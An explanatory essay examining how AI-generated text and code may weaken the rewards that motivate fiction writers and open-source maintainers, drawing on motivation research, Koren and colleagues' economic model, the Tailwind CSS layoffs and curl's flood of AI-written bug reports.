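# How AI-generated text and software affect people's motivation to write, program and do mathematics

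## Why people write fiction and free software

Most novels, short stories and free programs come from people who earn little or nothing from them. A writer may wait months for a magazine to reject a story, and a programmer may spend her evenings fixing a bug in software that large companies use without paying her. Mathematicians usually have a university salary, but journals do not pay them for theorems. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone has been able to get passable prose and working code by asking for it, and some people worry that others will stop doing this work for love if a machine can do it cheaply. The worry is partly about psychology (what people get out of the work) and partly about economics (what happens to the supply when they get less out of it). Researchers had been studying both for decades before AI was a factor.

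Anyone may read, use, change and share the code of open-source software, also called free software. Volunteers write much of it, and the core of the Linux operating system developed largely that way. A project's maintainers are the people who look after it, reviewing other people's changes and fixing faults.

### Inner and outer reasons

Psychologists distinguish between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation. Intrinsic motivation is wanting to do something for its own sake, because it is enjoyable, absorbing or meaningful, while extrinsic motivation is wanting to do it for what it brings, such as money, reputation, a job or readers. Most people have some of both. For example, someone might write ghost stories because she loses herself in them and also because she wants to win a prize.

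The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic motives is less clear than it sounds. Ryan and Deci (2020), in *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective*, sort extrinsic motives by how far a person has made them her own. At one end she acts for a reward or to escape punishment, and a little further along, to avoid guilt or keep up her self-esteem. Further still, she acts because she believes in the point of the task, even if it bores her. Under this scheme, a maintainer who hates writing user instructions, but spends a Sunday on them because she believes users deserve them, is extrinsically motivated and yet quite free. Open source researchers often classify that sense of duty as intrinsic, which is one reason their percentages differ from study to study.

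According to Ryan and Deci's self-determination theory, people tend to stay interested in activities that meet their needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness, and lose interest when something frustrates those needs. Autonomy is the sense that one's actions are one's own. Competence is the feeling of mastery, which grows best with tasks of the right difficulty and encouraging feedback. Relatedness is the sense of belonging and mattering to other people. Open-source programming is well suited to meeting all three needs, because programmers pick their own problems, can see whether their code runs, and may be thanked for it by strangers. Much of the supporting evidence comes from classrooms, so applying the theory to novelists and programmers requires a small extrapolation.

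Outside rewards can also weaken the interest people already have in an activity, an effect economists call crowding out. In 1971 Deci paid some college students to solve a puzzle they already found interesting, stopped paying them, and timed how long they kept at it unprompted. Their interest dropped compared with that of students who were never paid. In *Brick by Brick*, Ryan and Deci (2019) attribute this to a loss of autonomy, because people who are paid come to feel controlled by the money. Surveillance, threats and grading can have the same effect, whereas praise that simply tells people they are doing well tends to strengthen interest.

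Psychologists have disagreed for decades about whether rewards undermine interest. Bardach and Murayama's *The role of rewards in motivation* describes evidence on both sides. Deci and colleagues pooled the experiments in 1999 and found that rewards often undermined interest, while Cameron and colleagues did the same in 2001 and found that rewards tied to performance either raised interest or made no difference. Bardach and Murayama propose that a reward can help a reluctant beginner start but interfere with motivation once the person is curious. The undermining effect, known since the 1970s, has also appeared in recent work. In 2024 Holzmeister and colleagues replicated a result from Chao's 2017 paper, *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving*.

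Crowding out concerns rewards that somebody adds, though, and the risk from AI is mostly that it takes rewards away. The effect alone gives no reason to think that a novelist who loses her readers will enjoy writing less. That reason has to come from the three needs. A reader's letter is an outside reward, but the writer also learns from it that she is good at writing and that she matters to someone. If the letters stop, her inner motive may weaken along with the outer one. Crowding out is more relevant to the remedies, because paying volunteers for what AI has taken from them could weaken their inner motive.

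### What programmers say, and what they do

Open source puzzled economists in the early 2000s, and researchers have surveyed programmers about it ever since. In *Why Hackers Do What They Do*, Lakhani and Wolf (2005) surveyed 684 developers on 287 projects in 2001 and 2002 and let each pick up to three reasons for taking part. About 59% needed the software themselves, at work or outside it. Some 45% found the code intellectually stimulating to write, 41% wanted to improve their skills, and only 11% picked their reputation in the community. Although 87% received no direct payment, about 40% were either paid directly or worked on the project with a boss's knowledge, so not all were strictly volunteers.

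Lakhani and Wolf then found that, of these factors, a sense of being creative on the project was most strongly associated with longer hours. The associations with pay and with liking the team were each about half as strong, and the association with caring about reputation was about a third as strong. They also looked for crowding out and did not find it, since developers who were both paid and felt creative put in no fewer hours because of the combination. The result deserves its fame, but their final model accounted for only 18% of the variation in hours (on a logarithmic scale). Causation could also run the other way, because somebody who has put twenty hours into a project this week may well feel creative about it as a result.

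Two decades later, Gerosa, Wiese and colleagues (2021) asked 242 contributors similar questions in *The Shifting Sands of Motivation*. Of these, 93% agreed that they contributed to learn, 91% for fun, 67% for their careers and 28% for pay. Reputation rose from last of ten motives in Lakhani and Wolf's ranking to fifth when Gerosa and colleagues ranked the same ten, while needing the software for one's job fell from third to seventh. Nearly half of the respondents found the survey through a link on Twitter, so the sample may lean towards people who like an audience.

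Beginners and more experienced people gave different reasons for continuing. Of the 63 people with three years' experience or less, 24 mentioned learning and 12 mentioned a career. Of the 65 with fifteen years or more, five mentioned learning and one mentioned a career. This second group talked about altruism, and they talked about pay more than the beginners did. The counts are small, but the difference is clear. It matters for the newcomer pathway, the steps by which a beginner becomes an established author, maintainer or researcher, because people at the start of that path want skills and career prospects, and AI that programs well might make both less valuable.

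Such answers reveal less about behaviour than one would hope. *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (Omidmand and Nosratabadi, 2026) drew on 41 studies of open source and similar projects and separated what contributors intended to do from what they did. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, intrinsic motives correlated at 0.49 with the intention to continue but only 0.21 with effort. For extrinsic motives, the figures were 0.32 and 0.28. These results don't support the old belief that intrinsic motives are what get the work done, although the difference between 0.21 and 0.28 could easily be chance. The wider gap between intention and effort for intrinsic motives loses statistical significance without one extreme value from a single dissertation. A plausible reason for the gap is that volunteers have to find time for the work, while employers set aside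 hours for it.

A survey in which volunteers said AI disheartened them would therefore be rather weak evidence that they were about to stop. Omidmand and Nosratabadi also found no sign that money crowds out enjoyment. People who cared about money or received it tended to report slightly more enjoyment, perhaps because firms hire those who already like the work.

### Reputation as a signal

Economists had their own answer to the puzzle. Lerner and Tirole (2002), in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, start from the assumption that a programmer joins a project only if she gains by it on balance:

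$$\text{net benefit} = (b_0 - c_0) + (b_1 - c_1)$$

Here $b_0$ and $c_0$ are her immediate benefits and costs, and $b_1$ and $c_1$ are the later ones. The main cost is her time. The immediate benefits are a program that does what she needs and, if the project is "cool", some fun. The later benefits are better job offers or access to investors, and the esteem of her peers. Lerner and Tirole group these later benefits as a "signaling incentive", because they all depend on showing other people how good she is.

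They expect this incentive to be stronger when the right people can see the performance, when effort makes a large difference to it, and when the performance reveals a lot about talent. Open source meets these conditions well. Outsiders can read the code, see who wrote which part, and judge whether the problem was hard and the solution clever. They can't do this when a company keeps its code secret, and a supervisor may also have contributed to the result. This is why credit matters so much to open-source programmers, who regard quietly removing a contributor's name from a project as one of the worst offenses. The Apache project, which makes widely used web-server software, uses its website to thank even people who only report a fault.

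Later evidence fits parts of this. Hann and colleagues followed contributors to three Apache projects from 1998 to 2002 and found that making more contributions did not raise their wages, but those with a higher rank in the Apache organisation earned 13% to 27% more. In Omidmand and Nosratabadi's pooled data, wanting a reputation correlated with effort (0.35) on platforms that display points, ranks or badges. There was no correlation on platforms without them, though only three samples came from such platforms.

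Lerner and Tirole argue that programmers want other programmers to see their work, so they join projects they expect others to join. The same project can attract many contributors or almost none, depending on what programmers expect. A modest loss of contributors could therefore cause further losses. Lerner and Tirole see the same pattern in academic research, where a fashionable field draws people in partly because many colleagues will read the results.

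### What writers get

Fiction pays badly. In Britain, a survey by the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects some royalties for writers, found that authors who spent more than half their working time writing earned a median of £7,000 from it in 2022, down from £12,330 in 2006. In the United States, full-time authors who answered an Authors Guild survey earned a median of $10,000 from their books in 2022, or $20,000 including other work such as teaching, editing and talks. Both surveys cover authors of every kind, including novelists. The incomes date from before chatbots were widely used, so the fall in Britain had other causes.

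Short stories bring in less. At about eight US cents a word, a common professional rate among science fiction magazines, a 5,000-word story earns $400 if an editor accepts it. Even a contract with a large publisher may not pay enough to live on. Griffith Review's *A race to the bottom?* describes a first-time novelist in London whose advance was too small to support her while she wrote her second book. Her publisher also wanted to hold back the royalties on her first book until she had handed in the second, but her agent got that clause removed.

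Publication is a large part of what keeps writers going. An acceptance from an editor who rejects nearly everything is a signal to the writer, and to other writers, that the work is good. This is the same signal Lerner and Tirole describe, with an editor judging the work instead of people who read the code. In *AI isn't killing literature*, Machell writes that he still could not write with confidence after a master's degree in creative writing at the University of Edinburgh, and that it took years of practice before his rejections turned into acceptances. He adds that few creative-writing students ever sell a piece. Writers may also get notes from an editor, a circle of fellow writers, and eventually readers who look out for their next story. These meet the needs for competence and relatedness fairly directly, but a beginner has to keep going for years on the promise of them while getting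 almost none.

Machell does not think that AI writes well enough to displace professionals, but he wonders whether he would have had the motivation to learn if, as a teenager, he could have brought his ideas to life by describing them to a chatbot. This is one man's speculation, but it raises a concern about people who have not started yet, whose loss of motivation would be the hardest to measure.

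### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the worry runs as follows.

1. Fiction, open-source software and mathematics depend on enjoyment, readers, credit, community and the hope of a career, because they pay most people little or nothing directly.
2. AI-generated text and code reduce those rewards.
3. People respond by producing less, or by never starting.
4. Nothing makes good the loss: not the machines' own output, not newcomers whom AI draws in, and not some new source of money.

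The second step can happen in four ways. The first is loss of audience, where AI comes between makers and their users or readers, or competes for those people's attention. In "vibe coding", for instance, a person tells an AI agent what software she wants and barely looks at the code. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) argues that the maintainers of the free components in that software therefore gain users but lose the visits, questions, fault reports and thanks that used to come with use. The second is overloaded screening, where AI submissions that take little effort to produce use up the time of the editors and maintainers who select work. A magazine, for example, may have to stop accepting new stories because it receives too many machine-written ones. The third is loss of credit, where good work no longer proves skill or effort. An employer who admires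 a piece of code cannot tell whether the applicant wrote it. The fourth is loss of enjoyment, where working with AI, or beside it, makes the activity itself less rewarding. This might happen to a novelist who loves hunting for the right sentence and now spends her evenings choosing among sentences a machine wrote.

However, AI also draws people in by making work easier to produce. For example, a nurse who never learned to program can now build a rota app for her ward in a weekend.

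The best way to test whether people respond to outside rewards is to change a reward and watch what they do. *Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. Between June and October 2022 the researchers gave anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen new questions and followed 22,856 users. Within four weeks, 18.4% of those who received an upvote had answered somebody else's question, compared with 16.3% of those who didn't. The share who asked another question was also higher, at 28.8% compared with 27.1%. A second upvote had no further effect, and part of the effect on answering arose because an upvote makes a question more visible and so brings its author some help. People do respond to small outside rewards, here by about two percentage points, but the experiment didn't test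 whether they respond as much to losing one.

Testing the second step means measuring rewards such as visits, sales, reviews, waiting times at magazines and how employers judge a public record of code, both before and after AI arrived. Comparing the results with places that AI affected less would help a great deal, because readers and visitors also leave for other reasons. Enjoyment mostly has to be measured by asking people, preferably in experiments that randomly assign some of them to work with an AI tool.

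The third step requires counting what people make, but totals can mislead. The number of new books or programs may rise even as humans write fewer of them. A decline may also have begun too early to blame on AI, as on Stack Overflow, where contributions were falling before ChatGPT. People who never start leave no record, so the most informative figures are probably those for first-time contributors and first submissions.

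Testing the fourth step requires evidence about how readers and users are affected. Fewer people might write while readers still find as many good new novels as before, in which case only the writers would lose. Or output might hold steady for years because established maintainers and authors continue out of habit and loyalty, even though hardly anyone new is joining them. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to find out whether people still fix faults in widely used software, and whether the newcomers AI brings in stay long enough to take over the work.

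## Tailwind CSS: more use, fewer visitors

Tailwind CSS is a free, open-source toolkit for styling web pages. CSS (Cascading Style Sheets) is the language that controls how a page looks, and Tailwind lets programmers style a page by adding short, ready-made class names to it instead of writing separate style sheets. Adam Wathan started it more than nine years ago to make it easier to build interfaces in his own work. By 2025 it was the most popular toolkit of its kind, used by 51% of respondents to that year's State of CSS survey, according to BetaKit's *Tailwind finds “stable, long-term home” with Shopify acquisition* (2026). Its makers then ran short of money while its use was still growing.

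Wathan's company, Tailwind Labs, gave the toolkit away and sold page components and templates built with it. Customers found these products through the documentation. The Decoder's *Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim warning for every business* explains that before AI assistants, a programmer with a question searched Google, landed on Tailwind's documentation, saw the paid products there and perhaps bought one. Now a coding assistant answers her question in the program where she writes code, so she doesn't see the site.

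In November 2025 a contributor proposed a change to make Tailwind's documentation easier for language models to read. Wathan turned it down on 7 January 2026, the day after he laid off three of his four engineers. In his comment, reproduced in Willison (2026), he blamed the layoffs on "the brutal impact AI has had on our business". Traffic to the documentation was down about 40% from early 2023 and revenue was down close to 80%, although Tailwind was more popular than ever. *Tailwind CSS Announces 75% Layoffs as LLMs Reshape OSS Business Models* (Gooding, 2026) quotes his estimate, from his podcast, that Tailwind was about three times as popular as when traffic peaked. Revenue had fallen so slowly that he got used to it. When he made a proper forecast over the holidays, he found that in about six months the company would be unable to pay its staff.

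Wathan said he felt like an idiot for building something so widely used and not finding a way to pay eight people to work on it. He also wrote that every second he spent on "fun free things for the community" was a second he wasn't spending on rescuing the business. But the free toolkit kept going, and the free work he openly refused was a documentation file. A project with another source of income could afford to be more generous. Gooding mentions that Nuxt, another web toolkit, made its paid components free and welcomed language models to its documentation after the hosting company Vercel bought it.

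Within two days of the layoffs, Vercel, Google's AI Studio team and the AI website builder Lovable had promised to sponsor Tailwind, according to PPC Land's *Tech giants rush to sponsor Tailwind CSS after devastating layoffs*. The top sponsorship tier cost $5,000 a month. Tailwind Labs had advertised engineering jobs at $250,000 to $300,000 a year, so one engineer's salary equalled about four or five top-tier sponsorships. On its page for sponsors, Tailwind Labs promoted the fact that no big technology company owned Tailwind.

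That changed on 9 September 2026, when the company announced its sale to Shopify, a large Canadian e-commerce firm, for an undisclosed sum. In *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify*, Wathan wrote that the toolkit was installed over 110 million times a week, and promised that it would stay free and that the same team would maintain it. The company closed its paid products to new customers. Wathan gave no financial reason for the sale, and wrote that he had always wanted to develop the toolkit "in service of a real product".

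### How much of the fall came from lost visits

The 40% fall in visits to the documentation probably explains only part of the nearly 80% fall in revenue. If all sales came through the documentation, and each visitor was as likely to buy as before, revenue should have fallen by about 40%. Instead, revenue per visit must have dropped to about a third of its old level (0.2 ÷ 0.6). This estimate is rough because Wathan gave no starting date for the fall in revenue.

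AI may have caused some of the rest by replacing what Tailwind sells. Gooding quotes a commenter who pointed out that Tailwind's paid components are text, which AI models are good at producing. A programmer who can get a decent page layout by asking an AI model for one has less reason to pay $299 for a library of layouts, even if she still reads the documentation every day.

Other possible causes have little to do with AI. PPC Land points to free collections such as shadcn/ui, which offers similar components built on Tailwind. The pricing probably contributed too. In *Tailwind UI is now Tailwind Plus*, Wathan confirmed that customers paid once and kept access for life, so the company had to keep finding new buyers. After several years, it may have been running out of people who wanted the product but didn't have it. Figures from a similar toolkit that sold subscriptions would help separate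 these causes.

The drop in visits relative to use is better evidence for loss of audience. Use tripled while traffic fell to 60% of its earlier level, so visits per unit of use fell to about a fifth of what they had been. This drop probably overstates how much people's habits changed, because automated systems also install packages and experienced users have less to look up.

### A market for free software

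Koren and colleagues built a mathematical model of what would happen if many projects suffered this kind of loss. Their paper came out about two weeks after Wathan's comment and cites it, so Tailwind illustrates the model but isn't an independent test of it.

The model starts with users, each of whom picks one package (a reusable piece of software) from those that developers have shared. Packages differ in quality, $q$, and luck decides how well each one suits a particular user. The share of users who pick a package of quality $q$ is

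$$n(q) = \frac{q^{\sigma}}{m_s\,\bar{q}^{\,\sigma}}$$

where $m_s$ is the number of shared packages, $\bar{q}$ is their average quality, and $\sigma$ measures how readily users switch from one package to another. If $\sigma$ is 1.5, a package twice as good as its rival gets about 2.8 times as many users. User welfare, $U$, rises with the quality of the packages and also with their number, because a wider choice makes a good fit more likely:

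$$U = \bar{q}\,u\,m_s^{1/\sigma}$$

The term $u$ is how much a user gets out of a package of a given quality. AI raises it.

Developers pay twice. They first pay a cost $\Phi$ to design, build and test a program without knowing how good it will turn out. Quality is a lottery with a few big winners, in which the chance of exceeding any level $x$ is $x^{-\gamma}$. The minimum is 1, and if $\gamma$ is 3, one project in eight scores above 2. Once a developer knows the quality, she decides whether to pay a further cost $\tau$ to package, document and maintain the program for other people. She shares it only if

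$$\pi\,n(q) \geq \tau$$

where $\pi$ is her reward per user. Koren and colleagues interpret this broadly, as money, reputation and job prospects together. The condition sets a minimum quality for sharing, $q_0$. Given the shape of the lottery, the average quality of shared packages is always the same multiple of that minimum (about 1.6 with the values used below). The number of shared packages is proportional to $\pi/\tau$.

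People keep starting projects until the expected gain just covers the cost of building, a condition economists call free entry. This makes the number of projects started, $m$, proportional to $\pi/\Phi$. Even without AI, too few projects get started, because developers consider their own reward and not what users gain. Koren and colleagues put the cost of development at about 0.1% of what users get from it.

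Existing software also helps developers make new software:

$$\Phi = \kappa^{1-\beta}\,U^{-\beta}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the cost of human labour and $\beta$ is the weight of existing software in producing new software. If $\beta$ is one third, doubling $U$ makes a new program about 21% cheaper to build. Better packages therefore lead to more packages, and losing some packages makes the rest more expensive to produce.

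### What AI does to the market

Koren and colleagues then give the user a second choice. Having picked a package, she can use it directly, reading its documentation and perhaps reporting faults, or leave it to an AI agent. The share of use that goes through AI is

$$v = \frac{\zeta^{\theta}}{1+\zeta^{\theta}}$$

where $\zeta$ is how productive the AI route is compared with the direct one, and $\theta$ is how readily users switch between the two. When the routes are equally productive, $\zeta$ is 1 and half of use goes through AI. With $\theta$ at 3, raising $\zeta$ from 0.9 to 1.1 lifts the share from 42% to 57%, and at about 1.33 it reaches 70%. Users gain from having the extra option, since $u$ rises from 1 to $(1-v)^{-1/\theta}$, or about 1.49 when $v$ is 0.7.

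In the short run, only developers use AI this way. Their costs fall, while users still visit the documentation and reward them as before. In the long run, users switch too, and Koren and colleagues assume that only direct users bring any reward:

$$\pi = \bar{\pi}(1-v)$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is the old reward per user. The table gives the results for $\beta = 1/3$, $\gamma = 3$, $\sigma = 1.5$, $\theta = 3$ and $v = 0.7$, with the level before AI as 100%.

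| | Short run: only developers use AI | Long run: users do too |
|---|---|---|
| Projects started | 116% | 26% |
| Packages shared | 100% | 30% |
| Average quality of shared packages | 105% | 95% |
| User welfare | 105% | 64% |

In the short run, building becomes about 14% cheaper, so people start more projects. The number of shared packages stays the same because the extra projects compete for the same users, and only the better ones are worth sharing. Users gain a little from the higher quality.

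The long-run figures follow from the 70% cut in reward. Shared packages fall to 30% directly, since their number is proportional to $\pi$. The number of projects started would also fall to 30% if building cost the same as before, but with so many packages gone, building is about 16% dearer despite the help from AI, and 30% divided by 1.16 is 26%. In general,

$$\frac{m}{m_0} = (1-v)^{\,1+\beta(1/\sigma-1/\theta)/\eta}, \qquad \eta = 1-\frac{\beta}{\gamma}$$

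where $m_0$ is the number of projects before AI. Users get about 49% more out of each package, but that doesn't make up for losing 70% of the choice, and their welfare falls by more than a third.

Koren and colleagues' theorem about the long run implies that lost engagement lowers the quality threshold for sharing, although they write in their introduction that the threshold rises. The average quality of shared packages is a fixed multiple of the threshold, so if the average drops by 5%, the threshold must too. The number of rivals shrinks even faster than the reward per user, so weaker programs can find enough users to be worth sharing. The threshold rises only in the short run, when building gets easier and many new projects appear. The error in the introduction doesn't overturn the main result, but it changes what one would expect to see. In the long run, people would share a larger fraction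 of the programs they build, but far fewer programs in total, and those would be slightly worse on average.

### How far rewards can fall

Because AI makes building cheaper, developers could accept somewhat lower rewards and still start as many projects as before. Koren and colleagues work out how much lower:

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi_0} \geq (1-v)^{\omega}, \qquad \omega = \frac{1/\theta}{1/\beta+1/\sigma-1/\gamma}$$

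where $\pi_0$ is the reward per user before AI. With the values above, $\omega$ is 0.1 and the reward can fall by only about 11%. The margin is this thin because entry responds about 3.3 times as strongly to rewards as to the productivity of software.

To turn the bound into targets for funding, they split the reward into parts:

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi_0} = 1-(1-\alpha)\rho v$$

The share $\alpha$ of a developer's reward doesn't depend on how people use the software, and might come from a foundation grant. The rest does depend on it, and the developer loses a fraction $\rho$ of that part when a user switches to AI. If the whole reward depends on how people use the software, someone who works through AI must bring in at least 84% of what a direct user does. If AI users bring in nothing, at least 84% of the reward must come from sources such as grants and company licences. Koren and colleagues think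 current funding of this kind falls well short in many parts of open source, and they suggest that AI companies share revenue with maintainers.

A larger $\beta$ loosens the bound. At two thirds, which Koren and colleagues treat as a plausible upper limit, the reward can fall by about 20% and both 84% thresholds drop to 72%. But if the reward falls by the full 70%, a larger $\beta$ leaves only 21% of projects instead of 26%, because the feedback through building costs magnifies the loss of reward as well as the gain from AI. Koren and colleagues write that provision collapses faster when software contributes little to its own production, but their formula implies the opposite.

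The 84% thresholds are for keeping the number of projects from falling, but users can be as well off as before with fewer projects. Under the same equations, with $\beta$ back at one third, user welfare doesn't drop below its old level unless the reward per user falls by more than 45%. To keep the fall within that limit, AI users need to bring in only about 35% of what direct users do. At a 45% fall, almost half the projects and half the shared packages have gone, but average quality is unchanged and AI has made each package useful enough to compensate. Between an 11% and a 45% fall, there are fewer projects but users are no worse off. Someone who cares about people having the chance to make software will mind this much more than someone who only cares about having software to use.

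### The assumption about rewards

The example takes most of its numbers from other studies. The value of $\sigma$ comes from a study of video games sold in the United States between 1994 and 2002, and $\theta$ comes from experiments in which AI assistance raised programmers' productivity by 26% to 56%. The 70% share of AI use is illustrative. If it were 30%, the number of projects would fall to 67% of its old level instead of 26%. Users lose only because $\theta$ is larger than $\sigma$, meaning they switch between direct and AI use more readily than between packages. That seems reasonable, since both are ways of using the same package, but Koren and colleagues assume it without testing it.

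The result depends most on the assumption that the reward shrinks in exact proportion to direct use, and the evidence for that is thin. Koren and colleagues show that Tailwind's downloads rose while Stack Overflow questions about it fell, but activity across the whole site fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. The January 2026 version of *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* contains no experiments. *Who cleans up after the vibe coding party* describes later experiments by the same group with six coding models. Packages that the models often recommended gained many downloads but not the engagement that usually motivates maintainers to continue. This is more direct evidence of a gap between use and engagement, but it doesn't show that maintainers did less in response.

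The rule also leaves out enjoyment, because Koren and colleagues count only rewards that grow with the number of users. These include the later benefits Lerner and Tirole describe, but not the immediate ones, which are having fun and getting a program the developer needs herself. Contributors often give both as reasons for taking part.

The simplest way to put enjoyment into the model is to treat it as part of $\alpha$, the reward that doesn't depend on how people use the software. Suppose it makes up half of the total, and AI users contribute nothing to the other half. With 70% of use going through AI, the reward falls by 35% instead of 70%. The number of projects drops to 68% of its old level and shared packages to 65%, but user welfare rises by about 14%. A moderate amount of enjoyment is therefore enough to turn the predicted loss for users into a gain.

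This version may give enjoyment too much weight. It treats the $\alpha$ part as a reward per user, but solving a puzzle is about as much fun whether ten people use the result or ten million. One could instead treat fun as a discount on the cost of building. If the discount is the same percentage before and after AI, the figures in the table don't change. The discount leads more people to write software at both dates, but the last person to join still weighs the remaining cost against the reward from users, which has shrunk.

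This second result depends on the assumption that developers are all alike before they learn how good their programs are. Real programmers differ, and someone who would write her program even if nobody used it has no reason to quit when visitors stop coming. The developers most likely to quit are those who found the work barely worthwhile already.

Enjoyment probably also motivates people more to write the first version of a program than to maintain it. Writing something new is often absorbing, but answering hundreds of bug reports is a chore, and thanks from users help make it bearable. Losing contact with users could also reduce enjoyment, because that contact helps meet the needs for competence and relatedness. If so, $\alpha$ would shrink as AI use grew, and the calculation above would be too optimistic.

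### Whether open source is a business model

Chad Whitacre, who campaigns for companies to fund open source, objects to the paper's title. In *Fueling Open Source with Vibes & Money*, Whitacre (2026) argues that open source is a way for a community to develop software together, not a business model. Tailwind Labs was a business that subsidised an open-source project, and if the business fails, the project loses one subsidy. Whitacre accepts that AI breaks this way of making money and that maintainers need new sources of funding, but he denies that open source will die as a result.

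This seems right as a criticism of the title. After the layoffs Tailwind still had its code, its licence and its users, and its use was growing. The objection is weaker against the model, because $\pi$ includes reputation and job offers as well as sales. A volunteer who has never sold anything can still lose reputation and job offers if people use her work without knowing it. For Whitacre to avoid the model's conclusion, enough people must write and maintain software for reasons unconnected with its users. His description of open source as a "gift community" suggests that he thinks they do, but people who give something away generally like to know that someone received it.

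His main example of open source thriving is OpenClaw, an AI assistant that Peter Steinberger built by vibe coding. Within three months it was the 14th most popular project on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and had more stars, which users give to projects they like, than the official copy of Linux there. Steinberger is handing it to a foundation instead of building a company on it. OpenClaw is good evidence that software now takes less work to make, since one person produced something very popular so quickly.

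OpenClaw's success is weaker evidence about open source in general. Koren and colleagues report that only about 10 million of the roughly 125 million projects on GitHub have ever received a star, so one spectacular success is a poor guide to the typical project. OpenClaw also has the direct contact with users that Tailwind lost. People choose it by name, and enthusiasts hold meetings about it. The projects at greatest risk are the packages that an AI agent picks for a user, who may never learn their names. Koren and colleagues concede that their model distinguishes packages only by quality, so it can't separate those that people choose by name from those that agents pick for them.

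Whitacre also says that AI lets good programmers make contributions they would never have found time for. In his most striking example, Steve Faulkner of the internet company Cloudflare took a week to rebuild Next.js, a widely used toolkit for building websites.

### When an agent can rebuild a library

If an agent can reproduce a large library in a week, it may matter less that fewer people write libraries. Agents have done several such rebuilds since. *The value of open source* (Bleasel, 2026) describes how the developer Theo Browne's agents translated the compiler for the TypeScript programming language from one language to another. A compiler turns code into a form computers can run. The translated version passes nearly all of the official tests. The database company Neon had an agent copy its own customer control panel in about half a day for around $100.

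Koren and colleagues allow for only part of this. In their model, AI makes existing packages easier to use, but human labour still costs as much per hour and contributes as much to a new program as before. If AI also replaced some of that labour, $\kappa$ would fall. In the worked example, labour costs would have to drop to about a sixth for people to start as many projects as they did before AI. The number of shared packages would still be at 30%, because it depends on the reward and on the cost of sharing and upkeep. But the packages would be about 49% better on average, because developers would pick them from a much larger pool. Users would end up about as well off as before.

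The rebuilding of Next.js in a week makes saving five sixths of the labour sound plausible, but the work needed to copy a toolkit is a poor guide to the work needed to invent one. The original developers had already made most of the hard decisions about what the program should do, and their tests let an agent check its progress at every step. For this reason, the company behind the drawing tool tldraw suggested in February 2026 that it might move its tests to a private repository, although its founder later said the suggestion was mostly a joke.

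Upkeep is even harder to copy. Vercel, which makes Next.js, reported seven security holes in Cloudflare's version, vinext, in vinext's first week. The security company Hacktron found 24, including one that leaked login sessions between requests. Cloudflare has since released a finished version, with agents that follow the changes to Next.js every day. As Bleasel observes, the copy still depends on the Next.js team's work. If that team lost interest, Cloudflare's agents would have no new changes to follow.

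Rebuilding may also make people less willing to share. In March 2026 the maintainer of chardet, a small library that detects how a text file encodes its characters, rewrote it with help from the AI model Claude and released it under a more permissive licence. Mark Pilgrim, who wrote the original, objected that this wasn't an independent rewrite. Two lawyers who work on open source think the old licence probably no longer applies, but no court has ruled. If they are right, a programmer can no longer rely on a licence to make others share their improvements to her work, because they can have an agent rebuild it and license the result as they like.

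Some companies have already stopped sharing their code. Cal.com, which makes appointment-booking software, closed most of its code in April 2026, leaving a free version without several features. It said AI tools for finding security holes had made open code too dangerous. Discourse, which makes forum software, rejected that argument within days and kept its code open. In the model, such a danger raises $\tau$, the cost of sharing, and so reduces the number of shared packages even if people are as keen as before to write them.

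Bleasel thinks people valued the maintainers' knowledge, the community, and the confidence that somebody was reading and fixing the code, rather than the code itself, which anyone could always copy for free. He points out that the AI company Anthropic bought Bun, a free tool for running JavaScript programs, which earned no revenue according to its founder. Anthropic could have copied the code, but it paid for the people who worked on it instead.

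Shopify has done much the same with Tailwind. The team's pay no longer depends on how many people read the documentation, so in the model's terms nearly all of its reward now belongs to $\alpha$. This has saved a toolkit that is installed 110 million times a week and that Shopify's own software relies on. A volunteer who maintains a small package that other people's programs use indirectly is much less likely to find a buyer, and her users may not know she exists.

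## curl and the review of AI-written contributions

As AI spread, Tailwind's makers heard less from their users, but strangers with AI tools sent the maintainers of curl more than they could comfortably read. curl is a free program and library for transferring data over the internet. It runs in billions of installations, and Daniel Stenberg has led it for almost thirty years. Since late 2024, his small team has been dealing with long, technical-looking reports of security flaws that almost anyone can now produce in a few minutes.

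### Cheap to write, slow to check

Outsiders usually propose a change to an open-source project by sending a pull request, which the maintainers review and then either merge into the code or close. A reviewer has to decide whether the change works, whether it fits the program's design, and whether somebody will be able to maintain it years later. Until recently, the sender had to learn how the project worked to write a plausible change. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) points out that this effort limited the number of submissions.

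An AI agent can now write a plausible change without the sender learning anything. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) quotes a maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing graphs, who observed that AI "changes the cost balance between generating and reviewing code". Its starkest example is a 19,000-line pull request that a member of the committee that steers Node.js, a system for running JavaScript, generated with Claude Code. More than 80 developers then signed a petition to ban AI-assisted contributions. The sender was an insider, so reviewers can't avoid the problem just by trusting contributors they know.

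AI also helps reviewers. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey in which people who use AI estimated that it roughly halves the time they spend writing code and cuts the time they spend reviewing it by more than 40%. If everyone worked that way, the balance between writing and reviewing would hardly change. Reviewers are overloaded because many people send submissions they spent almost no time on, and a project can have thousands of potential contributors but only a few people it trusts to approve changes. Magazine editors face the same problem.

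### The end of the bug bounty

In April 2019 curl started a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for finding security flaws. The platform HackerOne hosted it, and a separate fund paid the rewards. Stenberg (2026) reports that researchers had earned over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities by the time the scheme ended, an average of more than $1,100 per vulnerability.

In earlier years more than 15% of the reports described real vulnerabilities. Their quality began to decline in the second half of 2024, and by July 2025 only about 5% were valid. Many of the invalid reports were AI slop (low-quality AI output) and described flaws that didn't exist. Stenberg wrote that handling them took "a serious mental toll". He was also tired of human reporters who argued at length that their finding was critical but wouldn't help to fix it. The bounty ended on 31 January 2026.

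Stenberg suspected that the money attracted much of the junk. But HackerOne's figures showed that comparable open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, had seen no meaningful increase over the same year. Money alone can't explain why the problem was so much worse at curl, and Stenberg doesn't claim to know the reason.
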